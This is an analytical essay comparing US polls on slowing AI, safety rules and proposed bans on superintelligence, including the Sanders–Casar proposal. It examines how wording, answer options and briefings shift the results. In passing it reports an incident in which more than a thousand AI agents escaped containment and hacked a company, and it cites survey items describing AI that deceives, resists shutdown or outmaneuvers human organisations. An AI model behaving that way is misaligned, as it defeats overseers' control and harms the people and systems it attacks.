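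Support for slowing AI may also depend on whether respondents hear arguments against it. In March 2023 the polling firm Data for Progress gave 1,194 likely voters a message for slowing AI and a message against it. AI Impacts lists the result as 56% to 35% in favor of slowing, a much narrower lead than the 72% to 12% in the AI Policy Institute's poll. In a later poll by the institute, *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*, respondents agreed by about 2 to 1 that the government should make sure companies don't go too fast. That ratio is also smaller than in the institute's earlier poll, perhaps because the question specified government action.

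### Keeping safety rules at the price of speed

In April and May 2025, Gallup partnered with the Special Competitive Studies Project to ask adults to choose between safety rules and speed. The Project is a nonprofit that wants the US to lead in AI and other technologies, so it had no obvious interest in a result that favored caution. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Another 9% wanted development as quickly as possible even if it meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

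Ipsos got a similar result when it asked a similar question of about 1,000 adults in April 2023. According to AI Impacts, 75% said unchecked development of AI was the bigger risk, and 21% said government regulation that slows it down was.

Gallup and its partner surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026, but the main findings in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) cover AI use, trust and training, and don't include a new figure for the trade-off. The closest thing to a repeat is Change Research's April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that voters generally support rules for safety and data security even if those rules slow development, but gives no percentages.

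Fox News has twice found the same 80% figure with questions that don't mention slower development. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 80% of registered voters thought regulation should put protecting the public interest first, while 19% thought it should put promoting innovation first.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) presents the other result, from December 2025, as a call for a slower pace. According to the Fox News topline, when the 1,001 voters were asked to choose a top priority for US policy, 80% chose "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" and 19% chose "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations". Neither option contains the word "slow", and development can be careful without being slow.

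Fox's own polling gives a reason to doubt the headline. Six weeks later, only about 6 in 10 voters told Fox that the use of AI was moving too quickly. Even if all of them would have chosen careful development, about 20% of voters must have chosen it without thinking that AI was moving too fast. The age patterns also suggest that the two questions measured different attitudes. Voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to choose careful development in December, but less likely to say in January that AI was moving too fast.

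The matching 80% figures from Gallup and Fox are partly a coincidence. Gallup let people say they were unsure, while almost all of Fox's voters chose an option. Among people with an opinion, 90% chose safety rules in Gallup's survey and 81% chose careful development in Fox's. Fox's fast option was probably more attractive because it included a global lead for the US, while Gallup's included weaker rules.

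### Why rules are more popular than slowing down

In most of these polls, about one American in ten wants AI to go faster. The share was 9% for Gallup, 11% for Public First and between 8% and 15% for the AI Policy Institute, depending on the version. The polls differ in the other options they offer. Slowing down was the choice of 33% when Public First also offered the current pace, and of 72% when the AI Policy Institute offered only slower or faster. Gallup's safety option suited both people who wanted AI to slow down and people who were satisfied with its speed but didn't want weaker rules, so this combined group was unsurprisingly larger.

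The wording of Gallup's option also helped. The word "maintain" makes the rules sound like something the country already has and would lose. The option also mentioned data security, which matters to many people who have no view on how fast AI should develop. When the AI Policy Institute listed seven risks from AI in July 2023, voters were most concerned about the use of AI to hack their personal data, at 81%. Vigers and Lall note that the survey did not explore which rules people wanted to keep, so it is unclear how much of the 80% is about advanced AI and how much is about privacy.

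The question mentions slower development only as a possible downside of safety rules. Respondents who doubt that the rules would slow companies down much can easily accept that downside. The 80% is therefore good evidence that people would tolerate some delay, such as a few months of safety testing before a release, in return for rules, but poor evidence that they want delay for its own sake.

More recent evidence suggests that many people who choose restraint would prefer rules if offered them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. They also preferred the ban to no regulation, by 63% to 17%.

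The same survey's questions about local data centers show the effect more clearly because the wording of the ban stayed the same. 57% chose a ban when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when the data center's AI systems had to meet safety requirements. The AI Policy Institute concludes that support for a ban on AI reflects opposition to unregulated AI more than a desire for prohibition. This conclusion suits the institute, which was promoting safety standards in that report, but the 19-point drop supports it.

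The same could be true of slowing down. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 question, "slow down" was the only option for people who simply wanted more oversight, and some of the 72% may have chosen it for that reason. People who were also offered rules might still support a slowdown, since a country can have both. A better test of how much people care about speed would keep the safety rules the same in both options and vary only the pace.

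## Measuring support for banning superintelligence until it is proven safe

A ban on superintelligence would stop one kind of system and might not slow the rest of the industry, so polls about the pace of AI don't measure support for such a ban. Pollsters first asked about these bans in 2023, two years before the Statement on Superintelligence, and most results since then have shown 58% to 67% in favor. The proposed bans differ greatly in what they would forbid and for how long, so the similar results may not reflect a settled opinion.

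### Two polls from 2023

The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* is a press release about a September 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 voters. It omits the poll's finding that 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligent AI. It does report that 67% wanted to restrict the power of AI models, and that 46% preferred to focus on powerful unknown threats, compared with 22% who preferred to focus on weaker known ones.

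These results are consistent with each other, but it is easy to endorse an aim, and a voter can want regulation to prevent superintelligence without having a legal ban in mind.

The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey that summer asked about bans directly. In it, 63% of adults supported a ban on developing artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centers large enough to train such AI. A worldwide limit on buildings and equipment is a drastic measure, and few respondents could have known how large such a data center would be. The nearly identical support for the two bans suggests that people were reacting more to the words "smarter than humans" than to how such AI would be prevented.

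AIMS gave no definitions because the researchers wanted to record what people already understood by the terms. Of the respondents, 34% thought that artificial general intelligence already existed, and 24% thought the same of artificial superintelligence. Some supporters of the ban may have wanted to stop something they believed already existed. Support was higher for global bans on AI-enhanced humans (71%) and robot-human hybrids (72%), so part of the 63% support may come from unease about futuristic technology in general.

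AI Impacts reviewed about 28 surveys from 2023 and concluded that most people supported pausing some AI development but not banning AI. The prospect of machines smarter than people seems to have made the public much more willing to accept a ban.

Neither 2023 poll seems to have mentioned a condition for lifting the ban, so someone who would accept superintelligence once it was safe could only say yes or no to preventing it.

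### What respondents read before they chose

The Future of Life Institute's poll offered respondents a conditional answer. Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults for the poll from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The question about how superhuman AI should be developed seems to have come near the end of a long questionnaire. The steps below follow the order of the firm's report, which is probably also the order of the questions.

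Respondents first described their knowledge and use of AI and how much they worried about its long-term effects. They then answered 16 questions about what AI could already do, including whether it can deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down. The firm counted both as existing abilities.

Next, respondents read a description of expert-level AI, with examples such as diagnosing patients and drafting contracts. They rated seven possible benefits as reasons to develop it and six risks as reasons not to.

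The survey then described superhuman AI as systems that would make discoveries far beyond the abilities of human researchers, "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations" and improve their own capabilities. It named Meta and OpenAI as companies that intend to build such systems. Respondents were also told that many AI researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks. A closing note described a controversy between proponents, who expect "enormous benefits", and critics, who warn of "extreme risks". Respondents then rated six more benefits and six more risks, including human extinction.

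By then, respondents had considered 25 reasons for or against advanced AI. They then estimated when each kind of AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause serious harm without proper safeguards. They also said who should make the decisions and rated several approaches to regulation. Finally, they gave their overall position on each kind of AI, followed only by some questions about where they got their information.

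### What the 64% is made of

Bryson Gillette sorted the answers into three groups. The "not bought in" group wanted no development at all, or none until someone had confirmed that the AI could be controlled and made safe. The "bought in" group wanted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The firm called the people in between "ambiguous". The table breaks each group down by answer, using figures from the firm, the Future of Life Institute and Transformer.

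| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 12% | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Remainder | About 4% | About 4% |

(The executive summary of the firm's report says that "just under 1-in-10" adults were bought in on expert-level AI. The profiles and tables later in the same report give 17%, which is almost certainly right.)

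The headline figure for superhuman AI, 64%, is the sum of the first two rows. It is a fair count of people who don't want companies to build superhuman AI yet, but the two groups disagree about what should happen later. The figure for a permanent ban is 30%, although some of the other 34% might accept one. The poll can't show which group is larger, because the margin of error on the difference between their shares is about 3.5 points before weighting and nearly 5 points with a design effect like AP-NORC's.

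This split also helps explain the older results. In AIMS, 63% supported a ban with no stated condition, about twice the share who told Bryson Gillette that superhuman AI should never be developed. The surveys were two years apart and used different samples and terms, so the comparison is loose. Still, the most likely explanation is that many people who want a ban for now will support any ban a pollster describes. If so, a yes-or-no question about banning superintelligence greatly overstates support for a permanent ban.

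Respondents were stricter about superhuman AI than about expert-level AI, but the totals of 64% and 57% understate the difference. The share who said "never" was 13 points higher for superhuman AI, while the conditional and ambiguous shares were each 6 points lower. The share who accepted ordinary or fast development hardly changed, so the stricter answers seem to have come mostly from people who were already cautious.

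However, most people who opposed superhuman AI also opposed expert-level AI. The firm reports that 18% of the people who were not bought in on superhuman AI were bought in on expert-level AI or ambiguous about it. That is about 12% of all adults. Nearly all the others, roughly half of all adults, wanted to stop or delay both. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave out much of what they objected to.

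The people who wanted to stop or delay superhuman AI resembled those who supported the six-month pause in 2023. They were older than average (45% were 55 or over), and 55% were women. In the bought-in group, 66% were men, 39% were under 35 and 22% worked in technology. Party differences were modest. The bought-in group leaned Republican, the ambiguous group leaned Democratic, and those not bought in were ideologically similar to adults overall.

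These answers describe how superhuman AI should be developed, but none mentions a law, so a respondent could choose "only after confirming" in the hope that companies would hold back voluntarily. The option also does not specify who would do the confirming. Someone who trusts a company's own safety tests could choose it, and so could someone who wants an international scientific body to approve every step. The 34% therefore measures agreement with a principle that the statement's prohibition would put into practice, but the prohibition is more demanding.

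### The immediate pause and heavy regulation

The same poll asked respondents to rate several approaches to advanced AI on a scale from strong support to strong opposition. Support for an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe was also 64%, according to the Future of Life Institute. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support and 12% opposition, and regulation "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before deployment, had about as much support.

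The two 64% figures are separate results from different kinds of question, so neither confirms the other. Respondents had to choose a single position on superhuman AI, but they could support as many of the approaches as they liked. Because 73% of adults supported slow development and 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 37% supported both.

That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a person could want a pause now and slow development afterwards, or accept either. But it means the 64% counts everyone who finds a pause acceptable, even if they would prefer something else. The pause was also broader than a ban on superhuman AI, because it covered advanced AI in general. When people had to pick one position, only 57% wanted to stop or delay expert-level AI, so at least 7% of adults supported the pause without taking that view.

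Regulation "like software" was the third most popular approach, ahead of the pause, so at least 64% must have supported it. It came first among men and in households earning more than $100,000. Unlike drug companies, American software companies don't normally need a regulator's approval before releasing a product. Many respondents were evidently content with either strict or light rules, though the Future of Life Institute summarizes the poll as showing a preference for oversight like that of pharmaceuticals over industry self-regulation.

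The ratings of people who work in AI are especially hard to reconcile. In this group, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was the most popular approach.

Support for the pause varied consistently between groups. It was one of the three most popular approaches among women and people without a college degree, and it came second in households earning less than $50,000 and among people who had never used AI tools. These rankings suggest that a pause appeals most to people who have gained least from AI so far, although the published results don't include a test of that explanation.

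### How the institute described the results

Max Tegmark's 95% who "don't want a race" include the roughly one adult in ten who accepted normal business processes, the 16% who were ambiguous, and the remaining 4% or so. Almost a third of the 95% had therefore not chosen any of the positions that the campaign was promoting. It would be accurate to say that 5% wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Whether everyone else opposes a "race" depends on what they think a race is, since companies can race through normal business processes.

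The Future of Life Institute also describes the 5% as supporters of "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". This is doubtful because normal business processes are arguably closer to the status quo than development at the greatest possible speed, and counting supporters of either gives 16%. The separate ratings also suggest a larger number. Among the 15% of adults who scored lowest on the poll's AI quiz, 39% supported unrestricted development, and those supporters alone make up about 6% of all adults. The 5% figure is low partly because people could choose only one position and were counted only if they chose the most extreme one.

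A different problem with the 64% is that sources describe the option inconsistently. In its write-up, the institute says the public wants "scientific agreement" on safety and control before anyone develops superhuman AI, and Hardin uses the same phrase in the press release. But Bryson Gillette describes the option as development "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe", and Transformer describes it in nearly the same way. Neither mentions scientists. "Scientific agreement" probably came from the statement's very similar phrase, "broad scientific consensus", and not from the question.

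The difference matters because scientific agreement is a much harder condition to meet. A company could satisfy itself within weeks that its own system is safe, but broad agreement among scientists might take decades or never come. Some respondents would have wanted the stricter condition and others might have found it excessive, but the poll doesn't show how many.

Hardin simplifies the result further by saying that the whole 64% think development should wait for scientific agreement, which leaves out the 30% who said it should never happen. Here the press release makes the public sound more moderate than the poll found, so not every simplification favored the campaign.

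The institute also believed that its poll was the first large public survey of American attitudes to developing this kind of AI. That is doubtful given the two polls from 2023, unless a sample of about 1,100 doesn't count as large. The 2025 poll's main contribution is that it separated permanent from conditional opposition, which seems to have been unusual.

### Whether the briefing changed the answers

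If a poll doesn't define superintelligence, people answer about whatever they imagine it to be. This can be a serious problem, since nearly a quarter of AIMS respondents thought superintelligence already existed. The AIMS result is a better argument for briefing respondents than any in the Future of Life Institute write-up, which says only that the pollster gave respondents brief descriptions and measured their understanding so that it could compare groups.

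But the briefing went well beyond a definition. It described an AI that can "outmaneuver human organizations," which makes it sound like an opponent. It said that superhuman AI could follow within weeks of expert-level AI, which is a contested forecast, and gave no opposing one. Respondents also rated loss of control and extinction as reasons not to develop superhuman AI, which primed them for an answer option about confirming that it can be controlled.

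However, the controversy notes were evenly worded, and respondents rated 13 benefits and 12 risks. Some of the benefits, such as curing diseases, were very attractive. People who had never thought about superintelligence heard more in its favor from this poll than they would have from a one-sentence question. It isn't obvious which way the whole briefing pushed them.

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults, conducted from July 30 to August 4, 2025, that gave respondents almost no briefing. The question said that "some experts" had proposed temporarily pausing work on AI that can beat people at "most tasks", until regulations are stronger. Of the respondents, 67% favored the pause (36% strongly and 31% somewhat), 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure.

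This is close to the 64% who supported an immediate pause in the institute's poll. The questions aren't equivalent, because stronger regulation is a milder condition than proof of safety, and Congress could meet it by passing a law. Respondents also heard that experts had proposed the pause, but not that other experts opposed it. However, Verasight recruited respondents partly at random, and it paid for the survey itself, so there is less reason to suspect that a sponsor's campaign shaped the question. The result makes it unlikely that the long briefing created the majority for caution.

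It is much less informative about the split between "never" and "only after confirming". A briefing could have influenced that choice more, because people who want caution have to decide how much they want, and a vivid description of superhuman AI might push them toward "never". The order of the questions may also explain part of the 13-point rise in "never". Respondents learned about superhuman AI as the more extreme version of something they had just considered, and some may have felt they should answer more strictly the second time.

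The simplest way to find out would be to give a random half of respondents only the definition before asking for their position. Without such a test, the poll is best read as measuring opinion after people have seen arguments on both sides. That may suit a statement calling for informed public consent, but it isn't the same as what voters think today.

### Other definitions, other results

Polls from 2026 use shorter descriptions. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters that Bryson Gillette released in its own name. The firm described superintelligent AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of respondents, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

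The change from 64% in 2025 to 58% in 2026 does not show that opposition fell. The 2025 figure is for adults and includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. In 2026, those people had to decide whether "oppose" described their view. If opinion had not changed and everyone in the "never" group was opposed, about 28 of the 34 points in the conditional group would have had to be opposed too. This is only a rough illustration, since some ambiguous respondents would presumably also have said "oppose". It is consistent with the AIMS result, where a question without conditions also drew far more than 30%.

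The later question also named companies as the builders. Voters could have been opposed even if they would trust a government or university laboratory with superintelligence, or because they distrust large technology companies whatever they make.

Support was much higher in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, in which 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, 8% disagreed and 10% were not sure. Democrats (84%) and Republicans (83%) agreed at almost the same rate.

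| Poll | Respondents | AI in question | What the percentage counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | 1,118 voters | Superintelligent AI | Want regulation to prevent it | 63% |
| AIMS, 2023 | 1,099 adults | Artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | Support a ban on developing it | 63% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Can outperform humans at most tasks | Favor a temporary pause until regulations are stronger | 67% |
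| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Say never, or only after confirming control and safety | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Smarter than humans | Agree that companies should not build it until they can demonstrate control | 82% |
| Mousicos, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Smarter than humans at nearly everything | Oppose companies building it | 58% |

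Differences in how superintelligence is defined don't explain the range of results very well. AI that outperforms humans at "most tasks" is a lower bar than AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all of them, yet the two definitions got similar results. Questions that used small variations of "smarter than humans" got 58%, 63% and 82%. Respondents probably don't distinguish finely between degrees of superhuman ability, although a law would have to.

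The form of the question seems to matter more. The 82% comes from a statement that is hard to reject, because disagreeing means saying that companies should be allowed to build something smarter than people before showing they can control it. The Future of Life Institute's poll let respondents choose other positions that sounded reasonable, such as normal business processes. Many of those who did would presumably have agreed with the statement if it had been the only one presented to them.

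Other surveys are compatible with either a firm or a soft majority. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that more than two-thirds of voters in a September 2026 Data for Progress poll agreed with the Sanders–Casar proposal. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Britain, ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports 60% support for prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans.

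The June 2026 survey shows how much answers from the same sample can vary with the question. In it, 82% of voters wanted control before construction, but voters also preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66% to 21%. That ban was also conditional, lasting only until research proved the systems safe.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A ban on anything more powerful than today's AI would take effect at once and reach well beyond superintelligence, so a voter could reject it and still oppose smarter-than-human AI. The standards option also required companies to build in guardrails that would keep AI from evading human control, so many voters may have thought it would give them the control they had asked for without stopping development. This wording made standards attractive, but supporters of a ban would face the same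 argument in any real debate. To measure how many people would still choose the ban, a pollster would have to limit it to superintelligence and offer strict standards for superintelligence as the alternative.

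## Polling a specific bill and offering more than two choices

Two polls published in September 2026 seemed to conflict on whether Americans want AI development to stop. On September 9, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress released a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Sixty-eight percent supported it and 25% opposed it. On September 18, CBS News reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

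Both results could be accurate, because Data for Progress measured how many voters would accept one proposal, while CBS asked which course people prefer. Someone who prefers slower development could support the bill because it seems better than doing nothing, and still say "slow it, don't stop it" when a pollster offers that answer.

The news was unusually alarming that month. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders announced the proposal on September 3, the day OpenAI released its Astra model, and cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the company Hugging Face. According to Common Dreams, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

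These events don't easily explain the difference between the polls. Data for Progress published its results the day after Coxon resigned, so it had probably done most of its interviews before the resignation. If the warnings had increased support for stopping AI, the later poll should have found more of it.

### What the voters had to judge

Support for the proposal was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. The 9-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is probably real but modest. If each group made up about a third of the sample, the margin of error on that gap would be nearly 7 points before weighting.

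Only 7% had no opinion. Among voters who took a side, 73% supported the proposal, about the same as in YouGov's mid-April and June 2023 polls on a six-month pause (72% to 76%). The similarity is odd because a permanent ban combined with an open-ended pause is much stricter than a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI development. Voters may have become more willing to restrict AI over those three years, or they may respond more to a proposal's general direction than to how far it goes.

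The proposal also had two parts, a pause and a ban, and voters had to accept or reject both. A package like this can get more support than either part would alone, because voters who like only one part may accept the other to get it. In an invented example, 35% of voters want both parts, 18% want only the pause, 15% want only the ban, 25% want neither and 7% are unsure. If everyone who likes at least one part accepts the package, it gets 68%, while the pause alone would get 53% and the ban alone 50%.

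Combining the parts could also have reduced support, if people rejected the whole proposal because they disliked one half. Verasight's 2025 poll provides a little evidence for this. In that poll, 81% of those who took a side favored a temporary pause until regulations are stronger, and the pause in the bill would end on a similar condition. Support for the package was lower, at 73%, which may be because some people disliked the permanent ban. The difference might also be due to the year between the polls, or to Data for Progress asking about legislation.

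The permanent ban is probably the less popular half of the bill. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, only 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed. If that share hadn't changed much by September 2026, more than half of the bill's supporters would have preferred a ban that could end.

These voters were also probably not judging the ban that Congress would vote on. Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill two weeks after Data for Progress released its results, and Axios noted then that the full text was not yet out. Sanders had described superintelligence in a post on X as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control. Common Dreams similarly describes the banned systems as ones that could surpass human cognition and resist being shut down.

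The definition in Sanders and Casar's one-page summary is much broader. It includes AI that only matches human performance, as well as AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level, whether or not the system resists being shut down. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people at most tasks. The ban could therefore apply to a product that was already on sale when the poll came out.

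Common Dreams doesn't give the question's wording or indicate that voters heard the broader definition. Support would probably have been lower if they had. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, the share who said "never" was 13 points lower for expert-level AI than for superhuman AI.

The article also doesn't say whether the question named the sponsors. I suspect it didn't, because support from 63% of Republicans would be surprisingly high for something introduced as a Bernie Sanders bill, but this is weak evidence. Axios points out that Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon had already both opposed data centers, so AI doesn't divide the parties in the usual way. Sponsorship could matter more in future polls, now that headlines such as *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) tie the bill to the Democratic Party's progressive wing.

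It is also unclear whether voters heard the case against the bill. When Data for Progress gave likely voters a message on each side in March 2023, 35% opposed slowing AI. Opposition to the 2026 proposal was 10 points lower, even though the proposal was far stronger. This could be because the 2026 question had no opposing message, or because voters had become more worried about AI since 2023.

### Why "slow down" takes support away from a ban

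Suppose that, of 100 voters, 23 most want AI development to stop, 45 most want it to slow down, 25 would leave it alone and 7 have no view. A pollster who asks them to choose among these options will find that they prefer slowing AI to stopping it by about two to one. Another pollster asks the same voters whether they support a pause and a ban. If the 45 who want a slowdown think the package is better than nothing, 68% will support it and 25% will oppose it, the same result Data for Progress found.

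The assumption about the 45 is the weak point in this example, because some people who want slower development would think both a pause and a ban are worse than no action. If a third of the 45 did, support would fall to 53% and opposition would rise to 40%. How people answer a question about a single bill therefore depends on what they think will happen without it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that around half of the respondents in its 2025 poll expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards". Those respondents could sensibly support a bill even if they find it too strict.

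The best evidence that this happens comes from the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey. One question set a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's against no regulation, and another set it against mandatory safety standards, or "guardrails". The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the results by party and shows that "no regulation" meant only users would be responsible for any illegal activity. The table compares support for the ban in each question with support for the Sanders–Casar proposal.

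| What voters could choose | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The temporary ban, over no regulation | 63% | 73% | 60% | 56% |
| The temporary ban, over mandatory guardrails | 21% | 26% | 19% | 18% |
| The Sanders–Casar proposal, support or oppose | 68% | 72% | 70% | 63% |

Support for the ban fell by about two-thirds in every group when the poll offered guardrails as an alternative. Republicans were more willing than Democrats to accept no regulation (24% to 11%), but large majorities of both parties preferred guardrails to a ban.

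In the poll, 63% of voters chose the ban over no regulation and 66% chose guardrails over the ban, so at least 29% (63 plus 66, minus 100) treated the ban as a second choice. The true share is probably higher. Those voters would count as supporters of a ban in one poll and as opponents in another, without changing their minds.

The institute didn't offer all three options in one question. If it had, around 21% of voters would probably have chosen the ban, since anyone whose favorite was the ban should also have preferred it to guardrails, and only 21% did. The share might have been slightly higher if some of the unsure voters had picked the ban. Either three in five voters or one in five would then have supported the same policy, depending on the number of options.

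More voters were also unsure when the only choices were a ban and no regulation (19%) than when guardrails were an option (13% or 14%). Some of the additional unsure voters may have wanted an option that wasn't offered.

The institute's questions about local data centers fit this explanation too. Adding safety rules raised the share who would allow a data center from 21% to 47%, while support for the ban fell by 19 points and the unsure share fell from 22% to 15%. Some undecided people seem to have switched to allowing a data center, as well as some who had chosen the ban.

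These results may exaggerate support for guardrails. Going by the question order in the topline, voters had already answered several questions about government safety reviews, and 86% had agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". They had then chosen between guardrails and no regulation before the ban came up. Some may have stuck with guardrails to be consistent. The guardrails option also mentioned no drawbacks or chance of failure. Still, these problems would have to be very large to explain a drop from 63% to 21%.

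For the same reason, support-or-oppose questions are a poor way to find out which of several policies people like best. In the institute's survey, 59% supported government safety testing of advanced models and 65% supported a formal safety review before release. Both figures are lower than the 68% for the Sanders–Casar proposal, but this does not show that voters prefer a pause and a ban to safety tests. The institute gave arguments for and against each measure, which may have reduced support, and voters may have become more worried over the summer.

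A question about a single bill can be useful, for example to a member of Congress who has to vote yes or no and wants to know how many constituents would accept the bill. But even then, some other policy is usually in place or under consideration. In June, the institute told respondents that White House officials were considering an executive order to create a formal review of advanced models. A voter who knew about that might have less reason to support a ban.

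### What "slow but not stop" can mean

The CBS headline doesn't show whether a halt is a fringe position or a serious one. The headline would be fair if 10% of Americans wanted to stop AI development and 60% wanted to slow it, but also if 35% wanted to stop it and 45% wanted to slow it.

The words "not stop" are also easy to misread as opposition to any halt. People who choose a slowdown over a halt prefer the slowdown, but some might still accept a halt if Congress offered nothing milder. Similarly, at least 37% of adults in the Future of Life Institute's poll supported both slow development and an immediate pause.

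CBS News reports that most Americans in its poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that pessimism about AI outweighed optimism. But respondents were also hopeful about scientific advances, which is a good reason not to want development to stop altogether.

Stopping "AI development" is also broader than what the bill's sponsors say they want. Someone could want medical AI to continue, chatbots to improve more slowly and nobody to build superintelligence. That person might choose "slow" in the CBS poll and also support the bill, and both answers would reflect their actual view. I don't think we can tell from the published results how much of the difference between the polls comes from this difference in scope and how much from the missing middle option. The AI Policy Institute's results show that the alternative offered can have a very large effect, but the ban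 it asked about was not limited to superintelligence.

A middle option can also attract people who have no firm opinion, because it feels safe. This could be a particular problem in polls on AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last of 13 issues that voters cared about. The politician Alex Bores's new organization, which commissioned the poll, had no obvious reason to want AI to rank last. If many people have given AI little thought, the share choosing "slow down" may overstate how many have settled on a slowdown, just as the share choosing "support" may overstate how many want a ban.

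In the same poll, half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, which is 18 points below support for the Sanders–Casar proposal that month. The samples and questions differ, but if both figures are roughly right, nearly one voter in five supported a pause and a ban without thinking that AI was moving too fast. A halt was probably not the first choice of most of those people.

### Polls from late September

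Two surveys from the end of September help to compare these readings, although their results are not about the bill. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) is the Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll in which 64% called the pace too fast. It also reports that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about half said the same about promoting technological innovation.

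At least 3 adults in 10 must therefore have rated both goals that highly. A slowdown or strict safety rules would suit them better than a halt, so this result supports the CBS reading. However, respondents could call every goal important, and were not asked what they would give up if control and innovation conflicted.

The other survey, by Bryson Gillette, is closer to the subject of the bill. Mousicos reports that 58% of respondents opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This supports the view that a majority can oppose superintelligence while most people don't want to stop AI in general. It also suggests that the Data for Progress result wasn't due only to the pause, since the Bryson Gillette question didn't include one.

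The drop from 68% to 58% is not good evidence that support for a ban fell during September, because the two polls asked different questions. A voter could dislike what the companies are doing without wanting a law against it, or could support the bill mainly for the pause. Any tendency to agree with whatever a pollster proposes would also have raised the Data for Progress figure, where the cautious answer was "support", and lowered Bryson Gillette's, where it was "oppose".

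## Naming competition with China in the question

Some voters who would accept a ban on superintelligence as better than doing nothing might reconsider if they expected China to keep developing it. President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have all argued that regulation could cost the United States its lead in AI, as Swartz notes. Pollsters raise this argument in two ways. Some name China's advance in the question as a possible result of caution, for instance by asking whether people want stricter rules even if China gets ahead. Others ask a question without mentioning China, then bring up China and ask the same people again.

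A poll question that mentions competition with China shows what people choose after hearing about it, but not how many would have chosen differently otherwise. Asking the same people before and after mentioning it shows whether their answers change, though the cause of any change is harder to identify.

### One question, asked twice

The best-documented before-and-after test is in America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates interviewed 2,000 registered voters online for the project from May 11 to 14, 2024. Its partner was Gingrich360, the company of the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich. The slides present four questions in this order:

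1. Voters chose between policies for developing AI "as quickly as possible" and policies that limit its development. Limits won by 66% to 19%, and 15% didn't know.
2. They read that if the United States slowed its AI development, China and its Communist Party could take the lead, and then chose the greater risk to Americans' safety. For 43% it was Chinese leadership, for 36% it was rapid AI development in the US, and 22% didn't know.
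3. They said how far they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI, and most had no trust in it.
4. They answered the opening question again, now with the word "Now" in front of it. Limits won by 50% to 33%, and 17% didn't know.

The lead for limits therefore shrank from 47 points (66 minus 19) to 17 points (50 minus 33). This 30-point drop makes the shift look larger than it was, because a lead moves by two points for every 1% of voters who switch sides. On balance, about one voter in six stopped choosing limits, and most of that loss went to the fastest option. Among voters who took a side, support for limits fell from 78% to 60%.

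Support for rapid development rose by 14 percentage points from 19%, a relative increase of nearly three-quarters. The slides call this a "14% increase". They also state that 14% of Americans changed their opinion in favor of rapid development, but 14 points is only the net change. If some people moved toward limits, more than 14% must have moved toward rapid development.

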